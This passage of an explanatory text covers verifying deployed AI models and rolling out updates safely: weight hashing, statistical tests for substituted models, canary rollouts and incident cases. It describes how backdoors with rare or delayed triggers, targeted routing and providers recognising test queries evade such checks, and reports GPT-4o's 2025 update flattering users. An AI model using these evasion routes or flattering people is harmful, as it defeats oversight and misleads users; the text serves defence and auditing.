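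With those reference hashes, the developer can check the model repeatedly while it serves customers. This can catch an intruder who alters the weights in memory, and also a hardware fault that changes a few bits. It isn't necessary to hash everything each time. A model of 100 gigabytes contains about 12 million blocks of 8,192 bytes. If an attacker has swapped the whole model, almost any block will reveal it. If the attacker has altered only 0.019% of the blocks (the share of parameters that Fogel and colleagues changed to plant their backdoor), a check of 25,000 random blocks would find the change with probability

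1 − (1 − 0.00019)^25,000 ≈ 0.99

That is only about 205 megabytes of data. The checks should run at random times, because an intruder who knows the schedule could restore the original weights shortly before each one. They should also run outside the intruder's control, because someone who has taken over the whole server could keep a clean copy of the model and hash that instead.

### Customers who see only the answers

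Suppose the delivery firm rents a language model to answer messages from its customers. The provider could save money by sending every tenth message to a cheaper model, and the firm would see only the text of the replies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service isn't available. The study compared answers from 24 of the models on offer with the known answer patterns of particular models. Eleven failed the comparison, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash was right 84% of the time through Google's own service and about 37% of the time through the resellers.

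Zhang and colleagues caution that a matching pattern is evidence of a model's identity, not proof, and that a reseller could switch models after passing the test. They tested only three resellers, chosen partly for their popularity, so their figures don't apply to the official services.

#### Why the answers never match exactly

If the stated model's weights are public, you can run the same request on a trusted copy and compare the answers, but they usually won't be identical, even if the provider is honest. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order differs between chips, and it can change on the same chip when it handles more requests at once. These tiny differences can change which token is most probable, and every later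 token then follows from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same model received one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the most probable token was always chosen.

Karvonen and colleagues get around this by sharing the random numbers. Many language models choose a token by giving each candidate i a score

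z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

and taking the highest. Here ℓ_i is the model's own score for the token, g_i is a random number and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. If the provider and the checker start from the same random seed, they have the same g_i and should nearly always choose the same token. In practice, they agree on more than 98% of tokens. When they disagree, the checker measures how far the provider's token falls below its own choice. Rounding usually produces a small gap, whereas another model produces larger ones.

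With 300 tokens, this method almost perfectly distinguished models compressed to four bits per weight from the originals. Small changes were harder to detect when the honest servers used two kinds of chip, because the checker then had to tolerate more variation. The method also works only if the provider shares its random seed or answers with the temperature at zero. Cryptographic proofs would give firmer evidence but are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

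#### Tests based on statistics

Without shared random numbers, a customer has to compare patterns over many answers. The null hypothesis is that the service runs the stated model. The test computes a number from the answers and rejects the null hypothesis if that number is larger than the stated model would plausibly produce. The false-alarm rate is how often the test rejects the null hypothesis when the service runs the stated model, and the power is how often it does so when the service runs a different one.

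Much of this work follows the pattern of Model Equality Testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets differ position by position. Later researchers have mainly used it as a baseline to outperform.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a much cheaper test for services that return token probabilities with their answers. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the logarithm of the probability of each likely token. They make ten requests at each of two times, average the values for each token and compare the averages. To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the 20 results into two random groups many times and count how often the groups differ by at least as much.

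The researchers tested the new method on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. Its AUC was 0.915, meaning it scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one about 92% of the time. Model Equality Testing had an AUC of 0.670. A quiz of 100 algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878, close enough to the new method's that the difference could be chance, but hourly testing would cost $332 a year with the quiz and 14 cents with the new method. Over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes among 189 services. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, so the number of real changes is uncertain.

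Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, revealed token probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a method that doesn't need them. It looks for prompts for which a model gives two tokens almost exactly the same probability. At temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so the model returns the same token every time.

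With too few requests, an unchanged model can appear to have changed. Suppose 50 earlier requests have shown both tokens, each with probability one half, and the customer sends the prompt three more times. An unchanged model will give the same token all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)^3, or 25%. With ten requests, this falls to 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues reduce the problem by combining five such prompts with three requests each. They report an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly tests, compared with 0.61 for Model Equality Testing at a similar cost. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

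Both methods detect a change since the first measurement. If the provider was already running the wrong model then, a later test will not detect the error unless the customer has a reliable reference for comparison.

#### Allowing for honest differences

An honest provider may choose its own temperature, add a default system prompt or discourage repeated words. A test whose null hypothesis allows only one exact set-up will wrongly flag many honest services. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether the answers fit any of 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups of the stated model.

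The customer sends 200 requests and runs each answer through a trusted copy of the model to measure how surprising it is. For an answer with tokens t = 1, 2, …, the score is

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

where s_t is the surprise at the actual token (minus the logarithm of its probability), H_t is the average surprise the model would expect at that point and σ_t² is the variance. An ordinary answer scores near zero. The test then adjusts the temperature until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, which absorbs most differences in settings. Answers from another model remain unusual, so the test counts scores above 3. In the main experiments, it raised an alarm if there were more than five to eight such answers out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

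The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that appeared honest. The next table shows the detection rate when a substitute model gave one in ten answers.

| Stated model and length of answers | Substitute | Power with 200 requests | Power with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Previous version, from an outside provider | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Previous version, from an outside provider | 69% | 93% |
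| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Previous version, from the developer's own service | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | A related Gemma model | 89% | 100% |

The test is good at detecting a model from another family but much less reliable at detecting the previous version of the same model. In the third row, it almost never detected the substitute, even when a quarter of the answers came from the substitute.

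Model Equality Testing had no power to detect the substitution in the short-answer experiments when a tenth of the answers were replaced. Neither did the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each answer among 100 from a trusted copy. Mei and colleagues adapted both methods to their own, broader null hypothesis, so these results don't mean that the older tests never work. But when they ran Model Equality Testing with settings closer to the original, it still missed two substitutes that supplied up to a quarter of the answers.

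A customer could repeat a weak test, but that would also make a false alarm more likely. With a power of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, a dishonest provider would fail at least one of ten independent tests 98% of the time, and an honest one would fail at least one 30% of the time. The customer would do better to treat the first alarm as a reason to send more requests than as proof.

A provider may also try to cheat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise test questions and use the stated model only for those. A stream of requests for one token after the letter "x" would be easy to recognise. Tests that use ordinary messages are harder to spot, so a customer with reason to suspect fraud should probably prefer them even though they cost more.

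#### Rare and targeted behaviour

All of these tests work best when the substitution affects a sizable share of the answers. They can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, just as tests in quarantine can. If the trigger occurs in one message out of 100,000, a test with 200 ordinary messages has a 0.2% chance of including it, and the other answers may look normal.

The tests for small changes are more likely to detect a backdoor, because training one into a model usually shifts many of its weights slightly, and those tests can sometimes detect a single step of training. But a new chip or a harmless update could set off the same alarm, so the customer would learn only that something had changed.

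Ordinary test requests, however many, won't expose the substitution if the saboteur leaves the original model in place and adds a rule that sends only certain messages to another one, because the approved model still answers everything else. The rule might target a single customer, and then everyone else's tests would pass. A customer worried about this needs either an attestation report that covers the routing software as well as the weights, or to run the model on its own machines.

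## Rolling out in stages and withdrawing a bad release

If the delivery firm signs the wrong driver and its tests miss the mistake, every robot will accept the file. A staged rollout limits the damage by giving the new driver to a few robots first, then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call the first stage a canary. In the scheme of *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the new version runs during this stage with limits on its traffic, permissions, workload or scope. It replaces the current version permanently only if it meets criteria that the developer set beforehand.

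Before any robot gets the new driver, the firm should write down those criteria, the waiting time and how to restore the previous driver. Once a trial is under way, people who want to ship the release will be tempted to explain away bad results.

### Choosing the first robots

The firm can begin with a shadow test, in which the current driver stays in control while the new one receives the same sensor data, and the firm records what the new one would have done. If the new driver were the opponent, the recorded actions would include steering towards people, but nobody would be put at risk because the vehicle would not carry them out.

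The first real drive should use one robot and an attendant with a stop button. An opponent that causes a collision every ten minutes would cause about 300 an hour across 50 robots, but with a single robot the attendant would notice the problem after one collision at most.

The next group, perhaps 50 robots, should resemble the whole fleet. The firm can pick them at random within each city and robot type, then compare them with similar robots still running the old driver. It should pick them after freezing the candidate and keep the list from the people who built the candidate, because a saboteur who knew the serial numbers could keep a backdoor inactive on those robots.

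Later groups can follow the pattern for data centres that the release engineer Vashishtha describes in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (2026). A release takes two weeks, the largest zones update last, and no two zones in the same region update on the same day.

The driver must also stay the same throughout the trial. If it learns as it drives, the robots will soon be running a version nobody tested. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore recommends treating each new version as a new candidate unless the developer has separately justified the learning method.

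Almost all the delay in a staged rollout comes from waiting. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a design for robots and other safety-critical agents, took 30.04 seconds to complete a switch in tests, and 30 seconds of that was the waiting period its designers had set. A real trial has to run long enough for the slowest fault to appear. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) gives the example of a memory leak, in which a program gradually uses up a device's memory, crashing some devices within minutes and others after hours. If the 50 robots restart every night, even a month-long trial won't reveal a fault that needs 30 hours of continuous running.

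### What a quiet trial can rule out

Suppose the new driver has the same small chance p of a harmful act in every robot-hour, and the hours are independent. The chance that one hour passes without a harmful act is 1 − p, and the chance that n hours do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one harmful act is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 50 robots run around the clock for 48 hours, n is 2,400 robot-hours. The trial then has about a 91% chance of revealing a problem that causes one harmful act per 1,000 hours, but only about a 2.4% chance if the rate is one per 100,000 hours. At that lower rate, the full fleet of 5,000 robots, running 120,000 robot-hours a day, would still commit about 1.2 harmful acts a day.

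The same formula gives a limit on p after a trial with no harmful acts. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a quiet trial would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. Drug researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. After two days and 2,400 total hours of operation without a harmful act, the upper bound is still one harmful act per 800 hours, or 150 a day across the full fleet.

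A larger group or a longer wait helps in the same way, by adding robot-hours.

| Trial | Robot-hours | Chance of detection at 1 per 1,000 hours | At 1 per 10,000 | At 1 per 100,000 | Upper bound if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 robots, 48 hours | 2,400 | 91% | 21% | 2.4% | 1 per 800 hours |
| 500 robots, 48 hours | 24,000 | Almost 100% | 91% | 21% | 1 per 8,000 hours |
| 50 robots, 14 days | 16,800 | Almost 100% | 81% | 15% | 1 per 5,600 hours |
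| 500 robots, 14 days | 168,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 81% | 1 per 56,000 hours |

To lower the bound to one per 100,000 hours, the firm would need 300,000 robot-hours without an incident. That would take 250 days with 50 robots or 25 days with 500.

However, a larger group also does more harm before the firm can react. If each robot commits an average of one harmful act per 1,000 hours, and people need four hours to recognise a problem and stop the robots, a group of 50 will commit an average of 0.2 more harmful acts in that time, while the full fleet would commit 20.

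Variety matters because the risk of failure differs from hour to hour. Suppose the new driver fails only on steep hills, where it averages one failure every 50 hours, and hills make up 5% of the fleet's driving. The overall rate is one failure per 1,000 hours. A group of 50 that matches the fleet will spend 120 of its 2,400 hours on hills and has a 91% chance of revealing the fault. If the firm doubles the share of hills in the trial, the chance rises to 99%. If it runs the whole trial in a flat city because that seems safer, the chance is zero.

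People also have to notice the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a drug trial without adverse events doesn't show that the drug is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the firm notices only half of its robots' harmful acts, it has to halve p in the formula, and the 91% falls to 70%.

A trial won't reveal a backdoor that is set to trigger on a date after the trial ends. Until that date p is zero, so adding robots or varying their routes wouldn't help, and a longer trial would help only if it ran past the date. An attacker who controls the trigger, such as a printed pattern, can wait until the rollout is complete. The firm has to rely on the model's provenance and on tests in quarantine to guard against both kinds of backdoor.

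### Signals and the stopping rule

The rollout should stop automatically if a robot commits a single serious harmful act or reports the wrong hash, or if several robots stop reporting, since a crashed robot can't send an alarm. The firm also needs signals that occur more often than injuries, such as hard braking, near misses and remote operators having to take over. For agents built on language models, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests watching for leaks of private data and unusual patterns of tool use.

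These more frequent signals are useful only when compared with a control group, because a wet week increases hard braking under any driver. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes automated checks that compare machines running the new version with a control group and decide whether the next phase goes ahead. It also describes tracking how often each check raises false alarms or misses faults.

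Machines that were already faulty before an update can also stop its rollout. A rollout that Vashishtha was running stopped automatically after six days because too many machines had failed to restart cleanly. Those machines had already been stuck for hours before the update arrived. The team changed the check to leave out such machines and finished the rollout nine days later.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely, as do repeated tests of a rented model. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour for 48 hours, would raise at least one false alarm up to about 91% of the time. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) solves this with a sequential probability ratio test, which developers can run continuously.

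A simple version for the delivery firm would work as follows. The old driver bumps into a kerb once in 200 hours, and the firm wants to know whether the new one does so three times as often. After T robot-hours and k bumps, the ratio between the probability of these results at the tripled rate and at the old rate is

3^k · e^(−T/100)

The firm stops the rollout if this ratio reaches 20. If the new driver is as good as the old one, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the firm checks the ratio. With 50 robots, half a day gives 600 robot-hours. Nine bumps in that time would stop the rollout, while the old driver would average three. If the rate has tripled, the test will usually stop the rollout after about ten hours.

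Most of these methods come from ordinary software. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that their use for models in changing conditions has been little studied formally. Conditions can change during the comparison, and the change that prompted the developer to retrain a model may also have corrupted the new version. A control group helps with changing conditions, but it can't reveal a fault that the old and new drivers share.

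Somebody also needs the authority to stop the rollout. The software should be able to halt it at any hour, and only a person should be able to resume it.

### Releases that passed their early checks

A trial can give the wrong result if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It first ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their results with those of users on the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the users who tried the update seemed to like it and that most automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

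The update's training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of feedback. A flattering model is likely to do well on both, so testing it on more users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A direct test for flattery might have caught the problem, but OpenAI's release process didn't include one.

The rollout also finished before anyone could act on what it revealed. It began on Thursday, April 24, and ended on Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. If the rollout had taken a week, most users might never have received the update. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

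Even a tiny first group would have revealed the fault in the update CrowdStrike released in July 2024. The security company released its main software in stages, starting with its own staff, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage releases of the settings used to detect new threats. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released faulty settings at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew them 78 minutes later. By then they had crashed Windows computers around the world.

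CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the settings made the program try to read a 21st input when it had only 20. The checking tool was wrongly set up for 21 inputs, so it approved the file. Earlier files had worked because they accepted any value in the last field, so the program never had to read it. The company now releases these settings in stages too, first to a canary group and then to gradually larger groups, with a wait between them. The delivery firm should stage a change to limits.yaml as carefully as a change of weights.

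Several changes at once can make a staged rollout hard to interpret. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 reached different users at different times, and Anthropic found that together they looked like broad, inconsistent deterioration. The delivery firm could avoid this by releasing a new driver and a new camera program separately, or at least by recording which robots have each one.

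Anthropic has promised "soak periods" for any change that might make the model less capable, during which it will watch the change before releasing it more widely. A soak period could have revealed the bug that deleted the agent's reasoning, if Anthropic had compared resumed sessions with and without the change. It might not have helped with the instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly, but an automated process may hide it until several tasks later. A trial should therefore include both direct and automated use.

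### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, enters new areas in steps, from closed-course trials to phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also installs software in stages, but its problem with school buses shows how a fault can still get through.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles when a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how they predicted other vehicles' movements. The new software wrongly treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, and they drove past while its stop arm was still out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, dates broad deployment to mid-September and the first known event to September 22. Any limited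 use before mid-September apparently didn't reveal the fault.

Waymo installed a correction in stages between November 5 and 17 and later recalled 3,067 vehicles. The recall filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The last citation was on November 14, when some cars had not yet received the correction.

The correction may not have been enough. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated its software. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, is examining incidents in Austin from January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had worked. Most of the violations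 had happened after Waymo said every car had the update. A correction therefore needs its own trial, with enough school buses to show whether the behaviour has stopped.

Some faults are too rare for any reasonable trial to catch. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, had a small fleet whose software could misjudge a car edging out of a driveway. The software had been on public roads since August 2024, more than eight months before a collision exposed the problem, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). In June 2026, a Zoox car drove into heavy smoke at a fire, about two months after the company released the car's software. Zoox found no other event of this kind, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

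When every earlier version has the same fault, an operator can limit where its vehicles drive. On April 20, 2026, the day a Waymo car drove into floodwater, the company restricted driving at times and places where fast roads were at high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo applied these restrictions to 3,791 vehicles, using weather controls and map changes, before it had a software fix.

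Such limits help only while they remain in place. Waymo's cars had also driven into closed freeway construction zones, 13 times according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. In June, the company recalled 3,871 vehicles and restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix (NHTSA, 2026). It had evidently resumed freeway driving by November, when California barred it from freeways after its cars entered another construction closure. Waymo then paused freeway driving in every market, its second such halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later that month, it was still working on a fix for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

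### Withdrawing a release

Zoox handled withdrawal well after the April 2025 collision. It stopped all its driverless cars that day. Two days later, simulations showed that the fault occurred only above 40 miles an hour, so Zoox resumed service on slower roads. It then found the cause, tested a correction, installed it on every affected vehicle and confirmed the installation before reopening the faster routes. This took nine days. Zoox was slower to correct a fault that made cars cross lane lines near intersections. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), it found 62 cases between August and December 2025, released a partial correction in November and released the rest to the fleet on December 19.

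#### Stopping safely and going back

As in quarantine, the stop command must not depend on the driver, so a small separate program should apply the brakes. But a robot that stops halfway across a road is also dangerous. Some of the Zoox cars that crossed lane lines had stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Robots on the pavement can brake at once, but a remote operator steers those on a road to the kerb.

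Each robot should keep the previous driver, version 12, in separate storage until the firm has committed to version 13. Robots reject releases with a lower counter, so to go back to version 12 the firm has to reissue it with a new, higher one. It can prepare and sign that release before the rollout starts, so that nobody has to do it during an emergency.

The firm also has to test returning to the previous version, because version 13 might, for example, convert the robot's maps to a format that version 12 can't read. Vashishtha's team moves its test machines to the new release and back 20 times over four days, and releases nothing until both the upgrade and the rollback work. If the firm suspects sabotage, it should also check when the intruder got in, because version 12 may have come from the same compromised machine. If it can't find a version it trusts, it should keep the robots parked.

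Withdrawing a release doesn't repair what it has already broken. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty settings in 78 minutes, but it took until July 29, ten days later, to get about 99% of its Windows sensors back online. Computers that crashed whenever they started couldn't download a correction, so people had to repair many of them by hand. The robots' update program should therefore run separately from the driver, so that it still works when the driver fails.

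Finally, the firm should check the robots' signed reports to confirm that version 13 is gone. InfoQ cites a user who found that Claude Code's system prompt still contained the instruction to keep answers short after Anthropic had announced that it was removed.

#### Preserving evidence

Installing version 12 could overwrite the evidence of what went wrong. Before installing it, the firm should copy the weights, settings, logs and sensor recordings from the robots involved, and keep a few robots switched off and unchanged. The hash of the file on the robot is especially useful because it helps show which part of the pipeline failed.

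| What the firm finds on the robot | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The approved hash, from the driver's training run | The tests missed a fault or a backdoor | Examine the training and add the failure to the tests |
| The approved hash, from the opponent's training run | The firm signed the wrong model | Check every other release that went through the same steps |
| A hash that is in no manifest | Somebody changed the file after signing, or the robot's check failed | Treat the robot and the registry as compromised |

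*Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends recording the hashes of the new and old versions, the start and end of the trial, the amount of exposure, the measurements, any alerts, the reason for any rollback and any steps taken to make up for harm. The amount of exposure is easy to forget, but without it nobody can tell whether two incidents in a trial are many or few.

#### Harm that remains

If the bad release has injured a pedestrian, returning to version 12 doesn't undo the injury. An agent built on a language model may have deleted files, sent messages or published private data, and restoring the old model doesn't reverse those actions either. The developer can only warn the people affected, restore whatever it has copies of and compensate them for the rest.

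Restricting irreversible actions during the trial is therefore sensible. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests that if an agent only reads and summarises documents, sending it a share of the traffic may be enough of a trial. An agent that can delete files should start by working on copies, or ask a person before each deletion. The delivery robots could begin at walking pace, which gives pedestrians more time to get out of the way and makes any collision less serious.

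### When waiting is the greater risk

A slow rollout leaves most machines on the old version, which is dangerous if the update closes a security hole. Suppose attackers have found a way to take over the firm's 5,000 robots. The firm releases a fix to 1% of the fleet for two days, 10% for two days and 50% for two days before giving it to everyone. Over those six days, robots without the fix run for a total of 23,900 robot-days.

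If attackers take over one unprotected robot in 10,000 each day, they will take over about 2.4 more robots because of the delay. If the correction has a 2% chance of a serious fault that would disable 500 robots, releasing it to the whole fleet at once would disable 10 robots on average. The slow rollout is then better, assuming the firm catches the fault early. But if attackers take over one robot in 1,000 each day, they will take over about 24 more because of the delay, and releasing the correction at once is better.

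A short staged rollout can beat both. If the firm waits one hour at 1% and one day at 10%, it loses only about 4.7 robots to the delay, even at the higher rate of attack. An hour is too short to reveal rare faults, but long enough to reveal one that disables robots as soon as it arrives. CrowdStrike's faulty settings crashed computers quickly, so a short staged rollout could have prevented most of the damage while keeping most of the speed.

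Staging a security fix has another drawback, because an attacker who captures one of the first robots to receive it can compare the old and new files and learn what was wrong. The firm should therefore finish an urgent rollout quickly once it has begun.

The choice is easier if the firm can protect the other robots in the meantime. It could turn off the feature that attackers are using, keep the robots away from places where attacks have happened, or park them. Waymo's restrictions on flood-prone roads similarly reduced the danger before a correction existed. Parking 5,000 robots for two days is expensive, but it may cost less than a rushed correction that injures someone.
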